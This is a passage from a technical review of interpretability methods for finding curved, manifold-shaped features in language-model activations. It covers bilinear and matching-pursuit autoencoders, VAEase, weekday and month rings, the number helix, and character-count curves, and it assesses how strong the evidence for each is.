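Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build a dictionary from expressions of this kind. Each latent is a quadratic function z = xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric matrix. They consider three increasingly general assumptions about W:

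- **Atomic:** W is built from one direction w, so the latent is (w·x)². It is large when the activation has a large component along w, whatever the sign.
- **Composite:** W is a weighted sum of a few such terms, drawn from a shared set of directions. Positive weights give latents whose level sets are ellipsoids, and mixed signs give hyperboloids.
- **Quadratic:** W can be any symmetric matrix.

A composite latent with W = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ equals 1 at every point of the circle, so one latent can detect the whole shape, but its value doesn't show where on the circle a point lies. Finding the position requires projecting the activation onto the eigenvectors of W with nonzero eigenvalues, which span the circle's plane. Dooms and colleagues plot activations this way.

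Their autoencoder doesn't reconstruct x. Its target is the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries in x. For Llama 3.1 8B that would be about 17 million numbers, so they compute the loss with a kernel trick that avoids building the matrix. Within the circle's plane, the target at angle θ is the sum of three fixed matrices:

- ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- ½ cos 2θ times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1)
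- ½ sin 2θ times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

The latent that detects the circle supplies only the first term, which accounts for half of the target's squared length. An exact reconstruction needs two more latents, which depend on the doubled angle 2θ. These take the same values at opposite points on the circle because x and −x give the same xxᵀ. Dooms and colleagues present this symmetry as an advantage for features where a direction and its opposite encode the same concept, but on a centred circle of months, January and July would have the same latent values.

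Sums cause a further difficulty. If an activation is a + b, the target becomes

(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + abᵀ + baᵀ

The last two terms depend on both factors. For two perpendicular contributions of equal length, they make up half of the target's squared length. For four, cross terms like these make up three quarters. A dictionary with latents only for the separate shapes can't reproduce these terms, and 128 factors form 8,128 pairs. The sparse sum of quadratic terms that Dooms and colleagues assume is therefore a different model from an additive mixture of manifolds, even when every manifold is a straight line.

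This should affect detection less than reconstruction. In the data of Fel and colleagues, a latent with the correct W for a circle would typically be within about 0.3 of 1 when the circle is active, and would average about 0.06 when it isn't. The eigenvectors of W would also give the right plane, so the latent could serve as a block for computing per-block R². However, training may not find such latents.

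The sparsity penalty may work against latents that cover a whole circle. Dooms and colleagues penalise each latent's Hoyer density, which compares the sum of its absolute values over many samples with the square root of the sum of their squares. The density ranges from 0 for a latent active on one sample to 1 for a latent equally active on all of them. If a circle appears in 4/128 of samples, a latent that covers all of it has a density of about 0.18, while an atomic latent along one axis of the plane has a density of about 0.14 because it is close to zero on part of the circle. The penalty therefore slightly favours splitting the plane into axes, although the reconstruction loss could outweigh it.

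Dooms and colleagues also prove that quadratic atoms are exponentially more selective than linear ones in high dimensions. For random unit vectors with 1,024 entries and a threshold of ½, they calculate that the quadratic atom fires about 10⁵⁶ times less often. The theorem is correct, but it mostly reflects the choice of threshold, because they apply the same threshold to w·x and to its square. The linear atom fires when w·x exceeds 0.5, while the quadratic atom fires only when |w·x| exceeds about 0.71. If the linear atom's threshold were also 0.71, the quadratic atom would fire twice as often, because it accepts both signs.

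The evidence that bilinear autoencoders find real structure comes mainly from language models. Composite latents consistently reduced the reconstruction error, and autoencoders with different assumptions about W recovered the same subspace of the input even though their dictionary entries differed. In Qwen 3.5, an open language model from Alibaba, one latent fires selectively on years and another on terms related to the United States. The agreement between designs is encouraging, but they share a training target and could share its biases. A much more direct test would be to plant circles and measure the principal angles between each circle's plane and the eigenvectors of its best latent.

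### Matching pursuit autoencoders

Costa and colleagues proposed matching pursuit SAEs in 2025. These keep single-direction atoms but choose them by matching pursuit, a simpler version of the orthogonal matching pursuit described earlier. The encoder subtracts each chosen atom's contribution before picking the next, and it doesn't refit the earlier latents.

This should help when atoms from different shapes overlap. Once the encoder subtracts a Tuesday atom, the part of the activation that Tuesday shares with a temperature atom is gone, so it no longer makes the temperature atom fire. But the encoder still counts each atom separately toward its sparsity. If a dictionary has 24 atoms around a circle, the first pick leaves a remainder of at most 13% of the radius, so the next pick will usually go to another shape. The dictionary will therefore probably tile the circle more cleanly rather than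 capture its plane.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, which looks for ways to stop block dictionaries from splitting shapes, raises the concern that the greedy rule may also encourage atoms for combinations of features. An atom for "cold Tuesday" would remove more of the activation in one step than an atom for "cold" or "Tuesday" alone, so the encoder would pick it first. None of the planted-manifold benchmarks discussed here includes a matching pursuit SAE, so its effect on curved features is still a prediction.

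### VAEase and the dimension of a manifold

The designs above all describe a shape through the linear subspace that contains it. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the dimension of the manifold itself. Its model, VAEase, combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that adds random noise to its latents during training. In a VAE, unneeded latents tend to become pure noise, so the number of latents that still carry information about an input estimates the local dimension.

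Lu and colleagues prove that the global minima of VAEase's training objective recover certain kinds of data spread over a union of manifolds. In experiments on synthetic and real data, including language-model activations, VAEase estimated manifold dimensions accurately. It also gave sparser latents than SAEs and VAEs of the same capacity without a larger reconstruction error.

With a nonlinear decoder, the number of latents can match the manifold's intrinsic dimension instead of its embedding dimension. A helix needs one latent because the decoder can bend a line into a helix, whereas a linear decoder needs three atoms to span it. No continuous encoder can map a circle to a line without merging some points, so the encoder has to use a second latent or cut the circle. If it cuts the circle, neighbouring points on either side of the cut get very different values.

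With a nonlinear decoder, a latent no longer corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space. There may be no atoms to compare with a planted plane, and setting the other latents to zero may not recover one factor's contribution. Restricted R² and principal angles therefore don't apply without changes.

A correct dimension estimate also wouldn't separate a sum into its factors. In the data of Fel and colleagues, the intrinsic dimensions of the four active factors add up to 5.4 on average. A model could estimate this total accurately for every activation without identifying which dimensions belong to which shape.

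### Union and sum

Lu and colleagues' theorem and the MFA's generative model both concern a union of manifolds, where each activation lies on one of many manifolds. This matches an additive mixture only when a single factor is active. Unions and additive mixtures are easy to confuse because a benchmark can use the same circles and spheres for both.

Several tests in earlier sections are union tests in this sense, including the two circles of Engels and colleagues, the hyperspheres of Michaud and colleagues and the curved shapes of Dalili and Mahdavi. An MFA could do very well on all of them and still be limited to 0.44 with four equal factors, so a high score on separate shapes is no reason to expect a method to work on their sum.

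Success on sums doesn't guarantee success on unions either, because settings that work for one can fail on the other. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, the Grassmannian dictionary did best with a budget of four blocks for four active factors. With a budget of eight, every factor split across several blocks. A dictionary tuned to four active factors would likewise have three surplus blocks on data with one active factor, and those blocks could end up representing parts of that factor's shape.

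Offsets can also reverse the ranking. If a circle's centre is far from the origin in a direction outside the circle's plane, an MFA stores that position in a centroid and needs two loadings for the circle. A block without an offset needs a third dimension to represent the circle, so a two-dimensional block fails on a shape that the MFA handles easily. Centring every planted factor hides this difference.

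A benchmark can cover both cases by keeping the shapes fixed and varying only the number of active factors, for example one, two, four and eight. If a method scores well with one factor and its score then falls roughly as in the table above, the method is probably averaging. If its score falls only slightly, overlap between the subspaces is a more likely cause.

It is harder to say which case real activations resemble. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 256 clusters, fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each, and reconstructed new activations using up to 16 of these subspaces at once. This explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional PCA. Both methods could use at most 256 dimensions per activation, but the first could use different dimensions for different activations, which gives it an advantage under either model. Comparing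 one 64-dimensional subspace per activation with four 16-dimensional ones would distinguish the two models better.

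## Calendar cycles in language models as a test case

Real activations come with no ground truth, so benchmark builders often use the known cyclic order of weekdays and months instead. Both lists are short enough to write out in full. Each weekday name is a single token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, so an experimenter can swap one day for another without changing the rest of the sentence.

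A known order also allows a check against chance. Seven items can sit around a circle in 360 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, and twelve items in about 20 million. A plot that shows the months in calendar order is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. For weekdays, the chance of a coincidence depends on how many plots were examined. Four pairs of components in each of 32 layers make 128 plots. If these were independent and the weekdays were arranged at random, at least one plot would show the right order about 30% of the time.

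### Extracting the reference shape

The published procedures have much in common:

1. Write sentence templates that suit every day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and fill in each day in turn.
2. Choose a layer and a token, usually the day's own token or the last token of the prompt, and record the activations there.
3. Subtract what the prompts share. The simplest way is to subtract the overall mean. A stricter way is to subtract, for each sentence, the mean over its seven versions.
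4. Average the activations for each day, which gives seven class means.
5. Project the results onto a few principal components, or fit a curve through the class means in the full activation space.

Each of these choices can hide a ring or create one. In the GPT-2 clusters of Engels and colleagues, the circle appears in the second and third components. The first is an intensity direction, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used prompts that give a clock time and a day. The first component was almost entirely clock time, and the ring was again in the second and third. A plot of only the first two components would have missed the ring in both studies.

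Bhalla and colleagues use nearly the same template for their weekday data, so their activations probably contain a clock-time direction as well as a ring. A benchmark that counted all the variance in these activations as part of the weekday shape would penalise a dictionary for correctly separating the weekday from the clock time.

Class means also don't show how widely activations spread around them. Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, the activations for one day scatter around their mean by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring means are 0.90 radii apart. At tokens after the day's name, the ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size, and a classifier can barely tell the days apart.

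The easiest way to create a ring by accident is to fit the projection to the labels. Seven centred class means can span six dimensions, and when they do, a linear map can send them to a regular heptagon in any order. Using only the top five components hardly helps, because a map fitted to random class means would still explain about five sixths of the circle's variance. Testing on new prompts doesn't help either if they contain the same seven days. A better control is to leave whole days out of the fit, or to repeat it with the day labels shuffled.

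### The evidence for circles

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". The table gives the number of correct answers.

| | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 fails at both tasks even though it has the circles, so a ring in the activations doesn't imply that a model can do calendar arithmetic.

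For the other two models, they fitted a linear probe that maps the top five components of the activation at the day or month token to a point on a unit circle. They then moved the activation to the position of another day or month on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that other day or month. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token. At layer 5 of Mistral, they also varied the distance from the circle's center as well as the angle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

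Clustering SAE atoms at layer 8 of Mistral gave a plane that worked nearly as well as the fitted probe. Each intervention's score is the model's remaining preference for the original answer over the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8, the SAE plane scored −2.01 and the probe scored −2.58. When applied to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the probe scored 0.03.

This is good evidence that the plane encodes the day and that later layers read the day from it. It's weaker evidence that the models calculate by moving around the circle, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* argues that Llama uses base-10 addition for such questions.

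Engels and colleagues also note that the days mostly sit in clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. To test for continuity, they looked for intermediate points by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In a plot of layer 30, the early versions lay slightly towards the previous day and the late versions slightly towards the next.

### Why text statistics produce a ring

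Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to the way words appear together. Their argument starts from simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence counts:

1. These models learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict.
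2. For months, each entry depends almost entirely on the number of months between the two words. January and March behave like June and August.
3. On a closed loop, a matrix with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. Each pair of principal components therefore traces a circle, and the n-th pair goes around n times a year.

Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the calendar. With many evenly spaced points on the loop, the radius of the n-th circle is then proportional to

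1/√(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how far the correlation reaches. The first pair gives the familiar ring, and the later pairs bend it out of its plane. However large σ is, with this exponential fall-off the first pair holds at most 66% of the variance of seven class means and 63% for twelve. If the theory is right, the weekday means span six dimensions and the month means eleven, and a benchmark that gives either an embedding dimension of 2 leaves out a third of the shape or more.

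Karkada and colleagues compare the predicted shapes with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations from a language model. The agreement is close, though for the language model the evidence is plots of the components and of the similarities between words. They also removed every sentence that mentions two months, and the ring remained in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that depend on the time of year, such as "snow", which can place December near January even if the two months never share a sentence.

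Any model that fits the statistics of text well should therefore have a ring, whether or not it uses the ring.

### Comparing the circle with rival shapes

Most of this work looks for a circle and finds one. The supervised multidimensional scaling of Tiblias and colleagues instead tries several shapes on the same activations. For each shape, it fits the projection W by minimising

Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

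where dᵢⱼ is again the distance that the shape implies, and then compares the shapes by their stress. The candidates include lines, semicircles, circles and unordered clusters, and some versions space the labels logarithmically.

For calendar dates, they used short stories about three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a question about who came first. A circle fitted best in most of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters. But when they kept the same dates and asked who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt formed separate clusters instead. The reference shape therefore depends on the prompt and token as well as the concept.

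The published scores don't show that dates fill in the ring better than month names, although 365 dates could in principle fill it much better than twelve months. The three models without instruction tuning scored between 2.1 and 3.1 on the negative logarithm of the stress, which means a stress of 0.04 to 0.12 if the logarithm is natural. A perfect circle with only twelve distinct points, one for each month, would have a stress of about 0.01 on the same dates, so a model that ignored the day of the month could score better than these three did.

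Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the subspaces they found. Llama's accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspace matters to the task, but not what shape the dates form there.

### What seven points leave open

Seven points barely constrain the curve between them. For example, suppose the days lie on the circle (cos θ, sin θ) at multiples of 360/7 degrees. Adding sin 7θ times any vector to the circle gives a new curve that can swing far from it between the days. The new curve still passes through the same seven points because sin 7θ is zero at each of them.

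Even a heptagon is hard to distinguish from a circle. The midpoint of each side is 10% closer to the centre than the circle is, which is small compared with the scatter in real text. For the twelve months, the difference is 3.4%. A smooth curve in a plot of weekdays is therefore mostly a choice made by the person who drew it.

Steering experiments seemed to support the smooth curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances between points along such fitted curves match distances between the output distributions those points produce. Moving the activation along the weekday curve changed the model's predictions smoothly from one day to the next.

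### Testing the gaps between the days

Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between the days have meaning in the model. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but ran most experiments on Llama. As in the steering study, they fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, through the seven class means. They also confirmed that the shortest closed route through the means visits the days in calendar order. This check uses the full activation space, so it doesn't depend on the choice of components.

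Earlier work had found that ordinary activations tend to sit in stable regions, where small changes have little effect on later layers. Gupta and colleagues therefore moved the layer 2 activation at the day's token around the curve in equal steps and measured the response near the output. The response was close to a staircase, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. A map of sensitivity over the surrounding disc showed seven regions of low sensitivity running outwards from the centre through the days. These are the spokes in the paper's title.

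The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the later layer is at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's span | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
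| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large along the ring, where a change moves the activation from one day towards another. In other directions it is modest in two models and absent in GPT-2 XL. If the gaps were just activations that the model doesn't normally produce, one would expect a clearer difference in every direction. Gupta and colleagues warn that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations that a model normally produces. To check whether the seven day names in the output were responsible for the pattern, they removed these names from the predictions. The pattern weakened, but seven peaks remained.

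These results also explain why steering was smooth in that study, which intervened at layer 28. That layer is close to the output, so a change in the activation passes almost directly into the probabilities. On the same prompts, an intervention at layer 2 produced the staircase.

**Time of day.** If the ring represented continuous time, Monday evening should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the small shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

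They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in an off-ring direction that separates "late" from "early" made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is strong evidence that Llama stores the time of day outside the weekday ring.

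A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean that the model is unsure which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and further sets that used percentages and odds. As the balance became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed near the line from the centre to one day or the other. At an even split, their distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than for prompts that gave the day as certain.

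The evidence here is less complete. The two clusters were too close to separate cleanly for neighbouring days, which matter most for a continuous ring. The experiment also had to use the activation at the final full stop, because the activation at the first day can't depend on the second. The ring is usually weak at later tokens.

The last test checked whether anything else in natural text might fill the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, each cut to 16 tokens and ending in a day of the week. The activations for each day were widely scattered, so the gaps looked full at first. The team then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 radii and left seven separate clusters.

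Subtracting the mean removes any shift shared by all seven days but not a rotation, so if evening contexts turned the ring towards the next day, the turn would still be visible. If the remaining scatter is the same in both directions, it amounts to about 9 degrees around the ring, compared with 26 degrees from a day to the midpoint between it and the next day. The context therefore mostly shifts the ring without turning it.

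### Using the ring as ground truth

Gupta and colleagues don't regard the ring as an artefact. Their results are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who moved activations between days, but they undermine the idea that the circle is continuous. For weekdays, the defensible ground truth is seven labelled positions in a known cyclic order. A benchmark can check whether a dictionary puts Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, but it has no correct answer for a point halfway between two adjacent days.

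Seven atoms that tile a continuous circle, with one active at a time, explain 93.5% of the variance. On seven evenly spaced points, they explain all of it, because every point lies exactly on an atom. If nothing lies between the days, those seven atoms are arguably the better description, since they are sparser and each has an obvious name. The best two atoms would still score a restricted R² of only 0.29, which looks like a failure to capture the circle.

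Under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, even seven clean spokes are reducible. If we rotate the plane so that one axis points along Monday's spoke, every Monday activation has a second coordinate of zero and no other day's activation does, so the shape is a mixture of features that never occur together. The case for treating the spokes as one unit has to rest on the similarity between neighbouring days and on how the model uses the plane.

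Weekdays may also be an unusually discrete case, because there are only seven of them. Years and colours have many more values, so they would be better places to look for a continuous shape, but nobody has yet run the full set of tests on them or on months.

### What dictionaries do with days, months and years

Bhalla and colleagues studied calendar concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with all five of their SAE designs. Their weekday plots colour points in the space around the class means by which latent is most active. The coloured regions correspond to different days, as they would under tiling, but such plots show separate patches even when an SAE captures the shape.

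The results for years are more informative. They used 199 prompts of the form "The date is" followed by a year, and plotted the activation of the ten strongest latents in each SAE against the year. These plots are called tuning curves, after similar plots in neuroscience. In most of the SAEs, some latents respond to the last digit, so they fire once every ten years, and others respond to the decade. Together, the two kinds could identify a year.

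A last-digit latent is hard to classify as either capture or tiling. It fires on only about 10% of the years, like a narrow tile, but those years are spread over the whole range. Its receptive-field spread, measured in years, would therefore be close to 1, which normally suggests capture. Its support size would also be right at the 10% threshold, so small changes in its activity would decide whether it counted at all. For periodic concepts like this, the tuning curves are more useful than either summary statistic.

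Dalili and Mahdavi compared how an SAE and their block dictionary, SASA, represent months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They kept every latent or block that fires on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. This left 77 SAE latents and 8 SASA blocks. One of the blocks holds the complete ring of months mentioned earlier, with the twelve means in calendar order. In the SAE, twelve different latents each dominate some part of the ring, and together they account for only 28% of the activity of the selected latents. In SASA, two blocks dominate the ring and account for 67% of the activity of the selected blocks.

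The comparison is less one-sided than it looks from these numbers. Each SASA block has eight atoms, so the eight blocks contain 64 directions, not many fewer than the SAE's 77. The dictionaries also differ in size and sparsity, with 65,536 atoms and about 285 active latents per token for the SAE, and 32,768 and 80 for SASA. Engels and colleagues had already found a ring of months in this SAE by clustering. The geometry is present in both dictionaries, but SASA doesn't require grouping the latents first.

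Dalili and Mahdavi's circle of months in GPT-2 is much weaker evidence. To draw it, they fitted a linear projection that maps the month means in one six-dimensional block towards evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. Twelve centred means can span eleven dimensions, so a random six-dimensional block would explain about 6/11 (55%) of the target circle. The seasons in the same plot are averages of their months, so they add no independent support.

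The table sorts the main dictionary results by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| SAE latents specialise in particular weekdays (Bhalla and colleagues) | Plot of the most active latent |
| SAE latents respond to the last digit or the decade of a year (Bhalla and colleagues) | Tuning curves, without a summary score |
| SAEs need more atoms than a shape's embedding dimension (Bhalla and colleagues) | Numerical score, averaged over all concepts |
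| SAEs spread months over many latents (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Counts and shares of activity |
| One Mistral block contains the full ring of months (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Projection plot of twelve means |
| One GPT-2 block contains a circle of months (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Projection fitted to the calendar |
| SASA blocks identify the member of a family better than SAE latents (Dalili and Mahdavi) | Accuracy averaged over ten families, with no separate figure for weekdays or months |

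The ring in Mistral is the most convincing of the plots because twelve months are very unlikely to fall into order by chance. But none of these results includes an R² for a single calendar shape, so they don't show how much of the ring a block or group of latents has recovered.

The substitution method of Gupta and colleagues could supply that number. It puts each of the seven days into the same sentence and subtracts the mean activation, which shows how each day differs from the average day in that context. These differences are the closest equivalent in natural data to the stored contributions of a planted benchmark. One could then run the dictionary on the same seven sentences, decode only the matched block or group, subtract its mean, and compute R² as for planted shapes. The target would include everything that changes with the day, such as Saturday's association with weekends, so even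 a perfect weekday block might score below 1. Months would work the same way, with twelve versions of each sentence.

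## Number codes, line positions and curve orientation as test cases

Seven weekdays are too few points to determine a manifold's shape, so a better natural test case needs a variable with more values. Whole numbers, positions along a line of text, the angle of a curve in an image and the position of a light in a rendered scene all have many more values, and an experimenter can set each of them exactly.

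### The number helix

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that language models represent numbers partly through periodic functions. Some of these repeat every two numbers and therefore separate odd from even, while slower ones track the approximate size of an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this idea into a formula for a specific shape. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation at the token for the number a as

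h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ))

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the matrix C by linear regression. With a single period T₁, the formula gives an ordinary helix, which circles an axis while moving steadily along it. They use four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100) and call the result a generalised helix.

The first three periods come from peaks in the Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations. The period of 100 was added because its component was also large and because our number system is base 10. The linear term reflects the first principal component, which rises almost linearly for the numbers 0 to 99. This component jumps at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. A benchmark that mixed two- and three-digit numbers would probably contain more than one curve.

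### Why the number helix needs eight dimensions

The planted helix in the synthetic benchmarks has one circle and one axis, so it spans three dimensions. The number helix has four circles that share one axis but lie in different planes. The axis takes one dimension, and the circles with periods 5, 10 and 100 take two each. The circle with period 2 takes only one, because sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a. The number helix therefore spans eight dimensions, although its intrinsic dimension is still 1.

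A three-dimensional block could therefore hold only part of the shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles grow roughly with their period, so such a block would probably keep the approximate size of the number and lose its last digit. Restricted R² with three atoms would have the same problem.

A dictionary that split the helix's eight dimensions into two blocks, rather than returning them as one, would arguably be right. If the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, the last digit and the tens digit are independent. The terms with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, while the other three depend almost entirely on the tens digit. By the reducibility test of Engels and colleagues, the helix then nearly splits into a five-dimensional feature for the last digit and a three-dimensional one for size. The year latents that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama divide years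 in much the same way, with some for the last digit and others for the decade.

### How well the helix fits

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation at the first number with a fitted version of the activation for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new answer. The table gives the largest effect at any layer. The PCA baseline keeps nine principal components, to match the nine functions in the formula, and the polynomial uses nine powers of a.

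| Task | Whole activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation and clearly outperforms PCA. But PCA does better on three of the six tasks, and the polynomial does as well as the helix on rounded division. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain structure that the formula leaves out. So the helix is good ground truth for what GPT-J uses in addition, but a dictionary that found other number-related directions would not necessarily be wrong.

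The helix fit passes two controls that are hard to apply to weekdays. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still works when used to patch the other 20%, and one fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers has no causal effect. Overfitting is also less of a concern with 100 numbers than with seven weekdays. Eight functions of a randomly ordered list would explain about 8% of the variance between the 100 mean activations, whereas six can explain all the variance between the seven weekdays.

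The controls provide less evidence about the points between the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with only the period 100 to numbers that don't end in 3, and found that the numbers ending in 3 fell roughly at their expected positions. This supports a smooth curve at that scale. On the circle with period 10, however, the whole numbers occupy only ten positions, so the path between neighbouring digits is as uncertain as the path between weekdays. One could at least repeat the test with period 10 and check whether numbers ending in 3 fall between those ending in 2 and 4.

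### Base-10 circles in calendar questions

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found more periods in Llama 3.1 8B, where probes trained on addition recovered sines and cosines of the sum with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periodic terms alone need eleven dimensions, so the right embedding dimension depends on the concept, the model and the point in the computation.

The same circles appear in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 at the final token and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activation from the month question into an addition prompt, the output was often 14 or, oddly, 114. Moving the sum from an addition prompt into a month question produced the corresponding month.

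In Llama, probes detect a ring of months at the input month's token throughout the network, but they can't reliably detect a ring for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25. A dictionary trained around layer 18, where Llama computes the sum, could therefore recover the geometry correctly and still show no ring of months at the final token. A benchmark has to specify the token and layer as well as the expected shape.

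The addition circles can also be traced to a set of 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group writes to the plane of its own circle. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer's feed-forward block reduced it only to 86%. The neurons are an unusually good reference for testing dictionaries because their output directions come from the model's weights, not from a curve fitted to activations. But the set may be incomplete, since the remaining errors mostly involve large numbers and the selection probably missed neurons with long periods.

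### A Fourier peak is weak evidence

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 are much easier to produce than the helix. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a list of how often each number appears in text. They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. The table gives the classifier's score for three networks of about 300 million parameters trained on the same text, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

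| | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had a larger Fourier peak at period 10 than the transformer, yet the classifier could not read the last digit from it. Fu and colleagues use a simple construction to show how this can happen. They write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and place it at Ar + Bm on a line. The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on the distances between the average positions for the ten last digits, and these distances depend only on A. With A = 1 and B = 0, each last digit has its own position. Changing B to 1 leaves the averages just as far apart but puts 3, 12, 21 and 30 at the same point.

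The same problem could mislead someone who scores a dictionary on class means. If a block's output is averaged over all numbers ending in each digit, the ten averages can form a clean circle even when individual numbers are thoroughly mixed. Scoring each number separately avoids this. The result means that a dictionary needs to recover more than the peaks, but it doesn't undermine the helix in large language models, since Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect classification of remainders in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

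They also changed the training text to find out where the usable structure comes from. Replacing every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, left the peaks almost unchanged but reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The peaks therefore reflect how often numbers occur, while the separation of remainders depends on the context around the numbers. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Štefánik and colleagues in which a model's arithmetic accuracy depends on how closely its output representation follows the expected sinusoids.

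These studies use probes, PCA and interventions, and none of them scores a dictionary on the number helix. The helix is a possible target, but the studies report no per-block or restricted R² for it.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last break. Gurnee and colleagues studied this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and adding new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the exact count at every token.

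The averages for the 150 character counts form a twisting curve, and explaining 95% of their variance takes six principal components. A linear probe nevertheless predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A high R² doesn't show that the curve is straight, because a linear probe can succeed as long as position along some direction increases steadily with the count. If all counts were equally common, this R² would still leave a typical error of about five characters.

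Gurnee and colleagues explain the extra dimensions by the need to tell nearby counts apart. On a straight line, 150 well-separated positions would require some very long activation vectors. A curve that bends through several dimensions can separate the counts while keeping the vectors at similar lengths. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the others, but that takes far more than six dimensions. Fitting this arrangement into six produces "ringing", in which the cosine similarity between two counts' vectors becomes negative and then positive again as the distance between the counts grows.

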